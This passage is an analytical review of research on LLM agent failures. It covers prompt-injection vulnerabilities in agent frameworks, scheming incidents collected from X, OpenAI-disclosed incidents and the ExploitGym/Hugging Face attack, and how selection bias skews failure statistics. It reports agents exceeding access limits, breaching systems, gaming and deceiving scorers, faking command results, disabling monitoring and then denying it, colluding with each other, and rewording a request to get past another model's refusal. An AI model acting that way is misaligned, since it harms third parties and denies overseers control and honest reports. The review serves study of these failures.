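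Incidents from a single system can show that a chain of events like the platform crisis is possible, but not how common such chains are. The system's owner can trace every step, which researchers reading a public tracker rarely can. Wu chose the incidents because they were silent, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all failures is silent, and they exclude failures that nobody has noticed. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which also helped build the system and drafted the paper, and there was no independent annotator.

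### Vulnerabilities in agent applications

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something they have no permission to do. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected 221 vulnerabilities from 50 popular open-source agent projects by searching the CVE database (a public catalog of known vulnerabilities), the projects' security notices, and any issues that mentioned security. They sorted the flaws into 14 types, seven components and 16 root causes, although the published abstract gives 15 root causes.

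The paper calls a vulnerability agent-specific if exploiting it necessarily involves the model, its prompts or the retrieval of documents. There are 82 of these (37.1%), and the other 139 (62.9%) are conventional flaws. The last column of the table applies this definition to the paper's list of causes and adds up to the same total.

| Component where the flaw takes effect | Vulnerabilities | Agent-specific |
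|---|---|---|
| User interface | 95 | 0 |
| Tools | 68 | 52 |
| Display of results | 29 | 3 |
| Document retrieval | 12 | 12 |
| Parser | 7 | 7 |
| Prompt management | 5 | 5 |
| Model | 3 | 3 |
| Outside the application | 2 | 0 |

The conventional flaws include missing permission checks and file requests that reach outside the permitted folder. Attackers could exploit these flaws without any knowledge of language models.

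Many of the others allow prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the model will read so that it follows them instead of the developer's. The attacker may be a user of the application or someone who controls a web page or document it reads. In 52 cases (24% of all the vulnerabilities), the application passed the model's output to a tool without checking it properly. One LlamaIndex component, for instance, turned plain-language questions into database queries and ran them, so a hostile user could tell the model to ignore its instructions and write a query that deleted data.

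The paper doesn't count prompt injection separately. Adding the flaws in parsers, prompt management and the display of model-written text to the 52 gives 67, or 30% of the vulnerabilities, so hostile text given to the model probably accounts for between a quarter and a third of them. The remaining 15 agent-specific flaws are mostly in code that loads documents or settings. For example, an attacker could plant a link that made a LangChain document loader fetch pages from a company's internal network, even if the model worked correctly.

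Shen and colleagues classify only three of the 221 vulnerabilities (1%) under the model. They classify 52 others under tools, where the damage occurs. Counting those 52 under the model would raise its share to 25%.

The flaws are generally serious, averaging 7.89 on CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 severity scale. Code injection, which lets an attacker run their own code, is both the most common type, with 48 cases, and the most severe, at 9.24. These scores rate what an attacker could do with a flaw and don't measure how often attackers have exploited it.

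The count may also understate flaws that depend on a model. LlamaIndex's developers responded to the database flaw by saying that this kind of feature will always be open to abuse and that people who build on it must use it safely. Under their policy, such flaws generally don't qualify for a CVE entry. Vulnerability databases may omit cases in which an agent misuses only the access its developers meant it to have.

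Developers tried to repair 159 of the vulnerabilities, but 43 of these remained exploitable. The failed repairs involved 24 of the 52 vulnerabilities in which applications passed unchecked model output to tools, and 19 of the other 169.

These flaws are hard to repair because the dangerous ability is often the purpose of the product. MetaGPT has to run the software it writes in order to test it, and a legitimate program may need to delete files. LangChain had a component that solved problems by running Python code the model had written. Its developers blocked some dangerous operations, security researchers found ways around the restrictions, and the developers blocked more. They eventually moved the component to a separate package for experimental features.

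Running a tool in an isolated environment limits the damage no matter what the model writes. Many projects offer isolation as an option, but developers used it to fix only 2 of the vulnerabilities, while they relied on filtering rules for 93.

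## Reports of agents deceiving users or exceeding their authority

Some agents exceed their authority without being tricked by an attacker, and some then give a false account of what they did. Alignment researchers look for such behavior because it could be a sign of scheming, which *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Most earlier evidence came from experiments, many of which critics consider artificial. The three researchers, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, therefore searched the social network X for cases from ordinary use and found 698 incidents between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026. The think tank's Loss of Control Observatory has continued the count.

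### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search collected posts that named an AI system, contained a word connected with scheming or with surprise and fear, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including the text in screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 by how strongly it supported a genuine case. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5, merged those about the same event, and left out experiments.

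| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

A score of 5 means that a transcript or screenshot shows behavior that looks misaligned, covert or both, and that an ordinary mistake is a less likely explanation. But the evidence may be incomplete, the behavior may be minor, or the report may be somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and none scored 9.

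In the only incident to score 8, an agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this.

An incident needs only one of the two elements of scheming to count as "scheming-related". An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated messages telling it to stop. The incident qualifies even though the agent apparently hid nothing and later acknowledged breaking the instructions. In a coding session, this would be an ordinary constraint violation. Another incident involved deception but hardly any misaligned goal. Claude Code asked Gemini to transcribe a YouTube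 video for a user, and Gemini refused. Claude Code then rewrote the request so that it appeared to be for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied.

The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Two experts agreed with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined score at 0.77. This version of kappa squares the distance between scores, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. That makes sense for a ten-point scale, but it gives little weight to the difference between a 4 and a 5, which decides whether a post counts. The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior, so the test doesn't show what share of the 895 posts an expert would accept.

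### Why 698 out of 183,420 is not a failure rate

Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, or about one in 263. The 183,420 items are posts that a cheap model thought might show misbehavior, so conversations in which nothing went wrong are almost entirely missing. The paper's abstract calls the items "transcripts", so a reader could easily mistake the 0.38% for the share of conversations in which an AI system schemed. A stricter filter that passed half as many posts but kept all the credible ones would have doubled the figure without any change in how agents behaved. The 698 also counts each event once, while the 183,420 can include many posts about the same event.

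Like an issue tracker, X doesn't show unreported incidents or, as the researchers acknowledge, the total number of sessions. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than 698, partly because many people who use AI aren't on X or can't share their employer's data.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To check whether people were simply paying more attention, Shaffer Shane and colleagues also tracked posts that passed the first filter, which increased 1.7-fold, and posts that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction, which increased 1.3-fold. Incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.61% of the posts that passed the first filter, so more complaints about AI in general can't explain the whole increase.

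Neither comparison controls for how much people used agents. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the study. If people ran five times as many agent sessions in the last month as in the first, incidents would have risen fivefold without agents misbehaving any more often. Users may also have become more likely to post screenshots that the scoring model rated convincing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider all these explanations possible, along with a real change in how models behave.

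*UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that the observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, 94% more than in June, and 1,664 in total by August. A summary in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* also reports a near doubling, to more than 300. These figures imply about 158 incidents in June, half as many as in the last month of the original study. July's average of 9.9 a day was almost the same as the 10.0 a day in February and March. Unless the observatory changed its methods, the count fell during the spring and then returned to its earlier level. If agent use kept growing over those months, as seems likely, reported incidents per session fell.

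### Lost files and false claims

The most harmful incidents reported on X are weak evidence of scheming. Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs, after the user asked it to clear a cache. Claude Code destroyed the infrastructure of a service that held two and a half years of student submissions. At Amazon Web Services, a coding agent called Kiro caused a 13-hour outage by deleting an environment to rebuild it. A misread instruction or a failure to foresee the consequences could explain each incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the worst harms they found are not conclusively the result of scheming.

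The evidence of deception is stronger in some less harmful cases. In one, Claude wrote a message approving the deployment of a website, deployed the site, and then told the user that the approval had come from them. Claude may have forged the user's consent. Or, because language models produce text by continuing a conversation, it may have written the user's next message by mistake and then treated it as real, which would make the false claim an error instead of a lie. The harness's log might show which happened, but a screenshot probably can't. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists invented consent among the behaviors in the later data too, so the same question could affect how to interpret a number of cases.

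Some reports also rely on a model's explanation of its own behavior. An agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug and invented data to make the fix look successful. It later said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The invented data is good evidence that the agent misled its user, but the explanation is much weaker evidence of why. This is because a model asked to explain a mistake tends to write something plausible, whether or not it is true.

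### The cases that OpenAI has published

A company that investigates its own agents can see much more than someone reading posts on X. It may have the full record of each action and the model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes before it answers or acts. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October, it had published 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

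OpenAI detected these cases and decided to publish them, so they can't show how often its agents misbehave. The company hasn't always been quick to disclose such cases. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes an incident earlier that year in which agents exchanged messages through a wiki. OpenAI kept quiet about the incident for weeks.

In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model doing a research task tried to get hospital data from a government website, which blocked it. The agent got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it had questioned several times in its chain of thought whether this was ethical. Over-persistence explains this better than unclear permission does, since the website had refused the request and OpenAI itself describes the model as "highly persistent". The grading may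 have made matters worse, because the model that assessed the agent's work marked some of these responses as correct.

Permission was less clear when a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made an unauthorized payment during a test. It used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't provided, after finding the wallet's details in public. Its chain of thought included the question of whether it had permission, followed by an argument that the money was "effectively abandoned". Forlini mentions no attempt to hide the payment, so this looks more like persistence in finishing the task than deception.

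A case from October 6 is better evidence of deception. A model that OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. False reports like these can mislead anyone who relies on them, and can affect what another model learns if OpenAI uses the grades in training. Forlini doesn't report a cause.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". This may be the same incident as the hospital case, but Forlini doesn't name the website in that case.

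Weak isolation clearly contributed to the Medicare breach, because the agent could reach a live government system. It's harder to tell why the agent went further than it should have. The delay in telling the government isn't evidence that the agent hid what it did, because OpenAI also took months to discover other cases in which the agent had written its doubts in its chain of thought.

The evidence is more mixed in two cases from October. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

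An agent might turn off monitoring because it gets in the way of a task, just as it might turn off a slow test. If the instruction was vague, the agent may also have interpreted it too broadly. Neither explains why the agent denied making the change. But agents often misreport their work in everyday coding sessions, and an agent that had lost the earlier steps from its context could deny them by mistake. Deliberate deception would be a much better explanation if the agent's chain of thought had mentioned the change just before the denial.

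### The attack on Hugging Face

The most thoroughly investigated case began in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They ran commands on its servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company connected the events on July 20.

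The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

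Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

Within a few hours, agents on the message board worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't include it, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

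Some agents searched Hugging Face for clues about it. METR used a language model to classify why 100 agents had joined the attack, all of them during the hour when the most agents joined. Most had several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
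| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the practice program | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks that learning about the scorer mattered more. It classified this as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a record of an earlier attempt could help an agent find a solution or learn about the scorer. METR also did not have time to check the classifications in detail. In both accounts, the agents were mostly trying to get a passing score.

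### Rival explanations of the attack

OpenAI attributes the incident largely to over-persistence. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and those that spent the most effort on reasoning accounted for most of the incident. Training probably encouraged this. In one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files or inspect the test system became more common, and the training process rewarded some of them. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who similarly argues that cheating becomes more likely when a scoring program misses it and rewards it anyway.

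The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and METR found that they often acknowledged exceeding this limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack joined in.

Some agents accepted permission from one another. One hesitated because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would cause unauthorized harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorization and continued. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams, which could have led them to trust messages from strangers. So confusion about permission helps explain how the attack spread, but not why the agents that started it did so.

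Weak isolation explains how the agents got so far. OpenAI hadn't applied many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It later found that using ChatGPT's harness and general instructions could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test more than 100-fold. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitoring system on these tests. It says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

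In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant these warnings were. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, although the agents would still have tried to cheat. The 100-fold difference shows that their tendency to cheat also depends heavily on the code and instructions around the model.

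There is also evidence of deception, mainly of the automated scorer. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed an interest in altering the records of what they had done. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to do this, their purpose was to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, all of which appeared to be small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a misleading description.

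This is somewhat reassuring, but people and automated scorers often rely on the same records. A tool that hides cheating from a scorer could also hide it from an investigator, regardless of why the agent built it.

The finding about humans is also one of METR's less secure results. The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, so they used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The first analysis agent to examine the malicious code change didn't make clear that the behavior was deceptive. METR warns that its report may be too charitable and that it can't rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents, though it found no specific case.

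METR also couldn't run experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. The agreed scope covered only events up to July 13 and excluded the questions of how training produced the behavior and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for investigations of this kind of question about how agents' motives arise.

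### Objections to the word "scheming"

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, groups the Hugging Face attack with incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It finds scheming, deception and manipulation among the behaviors involved, and emphasizes that no one specifically authorized the agents' actions.

One objection is that ordinary mistakes can look like scheming. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions or lost them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. They respond that the scoring model was instructed to assume a mistake when in doubt, and that mistakes will become a less plausible explanation as models become more capable. The instruction helps only if a post contains enough information to recognize a mistake.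 For example, Wu's assistant reported an invented "platform crisis" after the harness had given it error messages as source material. Someone who saw only the report could easily have accused the model of making up news.

People also object that a chain of thought may not show what led a model to act. A sentence like "I should conceal this from the user" is therefore weak evidence on its own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues agree, and they trust cases more when the agent's actions themselves were misaligned and covert. Some of the evidence from Hugging Face is of this kind, since the agents broke into a company's servers and faked the results of commands.

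Under the definition in *Scheming in the wild*, an agent's goal need only differ from what the developers or users intended. This answers a further objection, that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had no secret aim of their own and were trying to pass a test OpenAI had given them. OpenAI wanted to measure whether its models could exploit particular flaws, not whether they could fool a scorer. Some agents strayed even further from the task by giving up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

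The attack included some scheming by that definition, because agents pursued an unintended goal and tried to hide their methods from the system checking them. It is much weaker evidence of scheming in the sense of a plan to deceive the developers about a model's goals. The evidence for most of the 698 incidents on X supports a more modest description, such as "ignored an instruction" or "made a false claim".

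How developers should respond depends on the cause. If over-persistence was the main cause, rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible should make such attacks rarer, and OpenAI has begun to do this. If an agent is deliberately deceiving its developers, this training might only teach it to look more cooperative, so the developers would also need better monitoring and isolation.

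## Why the studies disagree about which failures dominate

All 698 incidents from X involve apparent misbehavior by an AI system because the researchers searched only for that. Issue trackers, session logs and incident databases also capture some failures more readily than others, though less obviously. Model behavior accounts for a tenth or less of the bugs in the tracker studies that measured it, but probably for most of what developers correct in coding sessions.

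Two more studies used test runs, so the number of attempts is known. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) labeled failures in 1,642 recorded runs of systems in which several agents divide up a job. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had three models make 900 attempts to fix real programming issues and examined the 243 that failed.

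| Study | Source | Unit counted | Left out | Leading class | Share due to model behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Code and issues of 100 retrieval applications | Defect pattern in an application | Any class for model errors | Context limit exceeded (85% of applications) | † |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five agent frameworks | Fixed bug | Unfixed bugs, application errors, task-level failures | General programming (52%) | † |
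| Shah and colleagues | 40 agent projects | Fault | Open issues, rejected changes | Schema mismatch (28%) | † |
| Zhang, Dai and colleagues | Trackers of three coding tools | Closed bug report | Duplicates, user mistakes, one-off wrong answers | API and integration (21%) | 7.5–10% |
| Chen and colleagues | Trackers of four agent projects | Discussed bug report | Bugs that can't involve a model call, issues with little discussion | Ignored instructions (26% of the 255 agent-reactive bugs) | 2.9–7.6% of 3,037 |
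| Chen, Yan and colleagues | Microsoft's AI services | High-severity incident | Less severe incidents | Infrastructure (27%) | † |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 coding sessions | Episode that a developer objected to | Failures that nobody objected to | Constraint violation (38%) | 56–81% of cause labels |
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 test runs | Failure label | Systems with a single agent | System design (44%) | † |
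| Jiang and colleagues | 900 test runs | Failed attempt | Elaborate harnesses, users, installation | Strategy and logic (37%) | 84% |

A dagger marks a cell that can't be compared with the others because the study has no separate class for the model's own mistakes. The remaining figures have different denominators, so averaging them would make no sense.

The range for Tang and colleagues comes from their cause labels, which add up to 106% of the episodes because some episodes have more than one. Four of the causes describe a choice by the agent: failing to follow a clear instruction, acting before checking the project, doing more than the developer asked, and letting a habit override an instruction. These make up 56% of the labels. The share would rise to 81% if the model were also responsible for every case where the cause could not be determined. Those cases include about half of the faulty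 implementations and false reports.

Even the 56% may be too high. If one in five of the ignored instructions never reached the model, perhaps because the harness dropped them, the figure would fall to 49%.

### How selection changes the shares

A failure has to pass two hurdles to appear in a study. Someone has to report it, and the report has to survive the researchers' filters. Let n be the number of failures of a given class that occur, r the chance that someone reports one, and k the chance that the report survives. The share of class i in the published data is then:

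observed share of class i = nᵢrᵢkᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼrⱼkⱼ

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Crashes | Behavioral failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that occur (n) | 400 | 600 |
| Chance of a report (r) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Chance of surviving the filters (k) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reports in the data (n × r × k) | 32 | 3.6 |

In this example, behavioral failures make up 60% of all failures but only 10% of the reports left after filtering (3.6 of 35.6). Differences in reporting have a larger effect than filtering. Before filtering, there would be 40 reports of crashes and 12 of behavioral failures, so the behavioral share would already have dropped to 23%.

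The same 1,000 failures could look very different in session logs, where r is the chance that the developer objects in the conversation. Suppose developers object to 30% of the behavioral failures but only 2% of the crashes, because they usually restart the program after a crash, and that half of all objections survive the filters. The data would then contain 90 behavioral failures and 4 crashes, so 96% of the failures in it would be behavioral. A developer whose login has expired may never start a session, in which case no log would record that failure.

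Only the differences between classes matter. If users reported every kind of failure ten times as often, the shares would stay the same.

The formula also shows roughly how much selection it would take to overturn a study's result. Zhang, Dai and colleagues attributed 826 bugs to API and integration errors, compared with 289 that most clearly involved the model's behavior. If a behavioral failure was about a third as likely as an integration failure to get into the data, the two were equally common in use. A gap of that size is quite plausible. Behavioral failures could also have made up half of all failures, but only if they were about one-twelfth as likely as other failures to get into the data, which would require a much stronger selection effect.

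### Issues with the wrong label

Many studies start from issues labeled "bug". In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) checked how reliable such labels are by reading 7,401 resolved issues from five open-source Java projects and reclassifying them using fixed rules. They found that 42.6% of the issues had the wrong type, and that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were something else.

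| What issues filed as bugs really were | Share |
|---|---|
| Bugs | 66.2% |
| Other work, such as tests and cleanup | 13.0% |
| Improvements to existing features | 9.0% |
| Documentation changes | 5.1% |
| Feature requests | 3.9% |
| Reorganization of code | 2.8% |

The opposite mistake was much rarer. Only 2.8% of issues labeled as feature requests and 2.3% of those labeled as improvement requests were really bugs. A raw count of issues labeled as bugs is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

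The 33.8% is a lower bound in one respect, because the second researcher rechecked only the issues that the first had marked as mislabeled. But it depends on a narrow definition of a bug. Herzig and colleagues counted a request to make a feature match its documentation as an improvement, a classification many users would dispute.

Their rules would also exclude the 51 documentation faults in the framework study by Zhang and colleagues. Without those, general programming faults would rise from 52% to 59% of the bugs and agent-specific faults from 22% to 25%, leaving the order unchanged.

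More recent studies of LLM software also discarded many reports. Zhang, Dai and colleagues removed 36% of the closed issues labeled as bugs, and Zhang and colleagues removed 92 of 501 candidates (18%). Both figures include duplicates, and the second also includes reports without a suitable fix, so neither measures mislabeling alone.

Mislabeling is a bigger problem when nobody reads the issues. For example, about 5% of the 18,161 bug reports collected by Chen and colleagues are estimated to be agent-reactive, but that estimate relies on keywords to identify bugs. If a third of the reports weren't bugs, and none of those were agent-reactive, the share would be 8%. The one-third rate comes from Java projects of more than a decade ago and may not apply to Codex or LangChain, so this only shows how sensitive the percentage is to mislabeling.

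### Closed and fixed reports

Restricting the data to closed or fixed issues affects some classes of failure more than others. This effect is measurable in the study by Chen and colleagues, which includes bugs that led to a change in the harness and bugs that didn't.

Developers merged a harness change for 12 of the 87 bugs that involved ignored instructions or false statements (14%), and for 50 of the other 168 (30%). Because of this difference, bugs involving those two behaviors would fall from 34% of the whole collection to 19% if a study included only bugs with a merged change.

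One reason the studies disagree is that a failure may be fixed in the model instead of in the application's code. If OpenAI trains its next model to respect users' edits, Codex's public repository might not contain any code change linked to the original complaint.

Zhang and colleagues counted no invented answers in their framework study because their definition excluded task-level failures. They also dropped issues that maintainers had closed as "not planned", a natural label for complaints that a framework's developers can't fix.

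Requiring that an issue be closed is a weaker filter than requiring that it be fixed, and it's hard to tell how this filter affects the share of issues about model behavior. Maintainers may leave a complaint open for months because nobody can reproduce it, or close it quickly for the same reason.

### Duplicates and recurring problems

Removing duplicates may increase the share of behavioral failures. People who hit the same crash will probably paste the same error message, so maintainers can easily merge their reports. When an agent ignores instructions, each user will describe a different instruction, and maintainers might recognize only some of these reports as the same problem and leave the rest as separate issues.

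Session studies can count one problem many times. Tang and colleagues found breakdowns in 52% of sessions that followed a session with a breakdown in the same repository, compared with 34% of those that followed a session without one. Malformed commands were especially persistent. When two consecutive sessions both had breakdowns and the first included a malformed command, the second was 4.1 times as likely to include one as the overall frequency of malformed commands would suggest. An agent that uses the wrong syntax for a developer's terminal every day for a week may produce seven episodes in the logs but at most one bug in a tracker.

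### Silent errors and reports written by AI

Behavioral failures are also harder to notice. In the collection by Chen and colleagues, 83% of the bugs that involved ignored instructions or false statements were silent errors, compared with 21% of the others. Somebody noticed and reported all of these bugs, so the difference among all failures is probably larger.

Nobody can calculate r from a tracker, because a tracker doesn't include unreported failures. The closest evidence is that Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in agents' work reports considerably more often than Tang and colleagues found developers objecting to such claims in the sessions they studied.

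Agents can now write bug reports. A user may ask the agent that failed to explain what went wrong, then post its answer. This could increase the number of reports of every kind, since writing one takes less effort. It could also change the apparent causes of failures. An agent with access to the harness's code may offer a detailed theory about a particular function, where a person would have written only that the agent ignored a request. A convincing but wrong theory could mislead researchers who, like Zhang, Dai and colleagues, judge causes from the written reports.

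In their study of repairs, Chen and colleagues ignored comments and code changes that came only from bots, but this doesn't exclude text that an agent wrote and a person posted under their own name. None of the studies in the table estimates how common reports written this way are, and it isn't clear whether they would raise or lower the share attributed to the model.

### Changing models

The studies also cover different generations of models. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting framework bugs in August 2025, while Chen and colleagues included everything from the start of each tracker until April 2026. Chen and colleagues' collection combines failures of flan-t5-xl, a small model that couldn't follow LangChain's template, with failures of much more capable models in Codex. A class of failure that was common three years ago can still make up a large share of the total after it has nearly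 disappeared.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues removed reports about obsolete versions of the tools. That is reasonable for a study of current defects, but when a tool receives new models every few months, a complaint about the model's behavior may become obsolete before anyone investigates it, and the filter could then exclude it.

The session data are also a poor basis for comparing models. The SpecStory logs don't record which model the developer used, and in SWE-chat, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses whose model is known. Tang and colleagues therefore didn't compare models. If other models ignore instructions more or less often than Claude, the figures for command-line tools would change as developers switched to them.

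### Failures in test runs

In a test, researchers choose the tasks and record every attempt, so they know how often the agents failed without depending on anyone to report it. They also decide which kinds of failure can occur.

Jiang and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in Python projects that human engineers have checked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each tried every task three times using mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness that runs the model's commands in a terminal. The researchers chose it so that failures would reflect the model's reasoning and not the software around it. No attempt ended because it ran out of time, steps or money.

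Three of the researchers compared the failed patches with the patches the projects' developers had written. They labeled each failure only by its earliest decisive mistake.

| Where the attempt went wrong | Failures | Share of 243 failures | Share of 900 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29% | 7.9% |
| Finding all the code to change | 17 | 7% | 1.9% |
| Choosing and working out a repair | 90 | 37% | 10.0% |
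| Carrying out the edit | 4 | 2% | 0.4% |
| Passing the final tests | 61 | 25% | 6.8% |

Forty of the 61 failures in the last row were plausible patches that the tests rejected for reasons the agent could hardly have known. In one Django task, Gemini passed an option to Python as two items in a list. Python accepts this, but the test required one combined item. Excluding these 40 leaves 203 failures, which is 84% of the original 243 and 23% of all attempts.

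The 84% can't be compared with the 10% from the coding tools' trackers, because the researchers prepared the environment before the first attempt. That removed most of the causes that dominate the trackers, such as expired logins, broken installations and frozen displays. The 23% is still useful on its own because it is a failure rate, so it doesn't depend on how many other things went wrong.

Here too, the number of failures depends on whether one counts attempts or tasks. Gemini failed 82 attempts, and those failures came from 31 tasks. It failed 24 of those tasks on all three attempts, which accounts for 72 of the failures. It solved the other 7 on some attempts, and the remaining 69 tasks on every attempt.

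One of the four failed edits shows how a mistake can be hard to classify even with a complete record. GPT-5 found the right repair for a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but its editing command matched nothing in the file and still reported success. When the tests kept failing, GPT-5 concluded that the repair was wrong and replaced it with a worse one. Jiang and colleagues classified this as a tool failure. A developer who saw only the final code would probably have called it a faulty implementation, and a harness designer might argue that the editing tool should have reported that nothing had changed.

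The studies also differ on whether an agent should have followed the user's suggestion. In 27 of the failures, the agent followed a misleading hint in the issue or a leftover comment in the code. For another scikit-learn bug, the reporter had speculated that the program could cap certain values at 1. Gemini based its repair on that idea, which was mathematically unsound and which the project's developers had ignored. In the session logs, by contrast, the most common complaint is that agents don't follow the user's instructions. A hint is weaker than an instruction, but training a model to comply more readily could reduce these complaints while making it more likely to follow misleading hints.

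### Multi-agent systems and the problem of blame

Cemri and colleagues studied seven multi-agent systems that ran on older models such as GPT-4o. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but each had different tasks, so these rates don't show which system was best. The researchers defined 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Share of failure labels | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
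| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

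"Inter-agent misalignment" here means a breakdown in how agents work together and doesn't imply that any of them had a hidden goal.

The share of failures attributed to the model depends on whether they are classified by category name or by individual mode. The category names attribute none of the labels to the model and suggest that the design of these systems was the main problem. However, disobeying the task's requirements is close to what Tang and colleagues call a constraint violation, and an agent can act against its own reasoning without any other agent being involved. Counting those two modes as model behavior, along with repeated steps and disobeying an assigned role (1.5%), would attribute 42% of the labels to the model.

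Cemri and colleagues have a reason to classify repeated steps as a design failure, since a better design might well prevent them. Shao and colleagues made a similar choice when they filed invented answers under integration. Both classifications identify what a developer could change, which may differ from what went wrong first.

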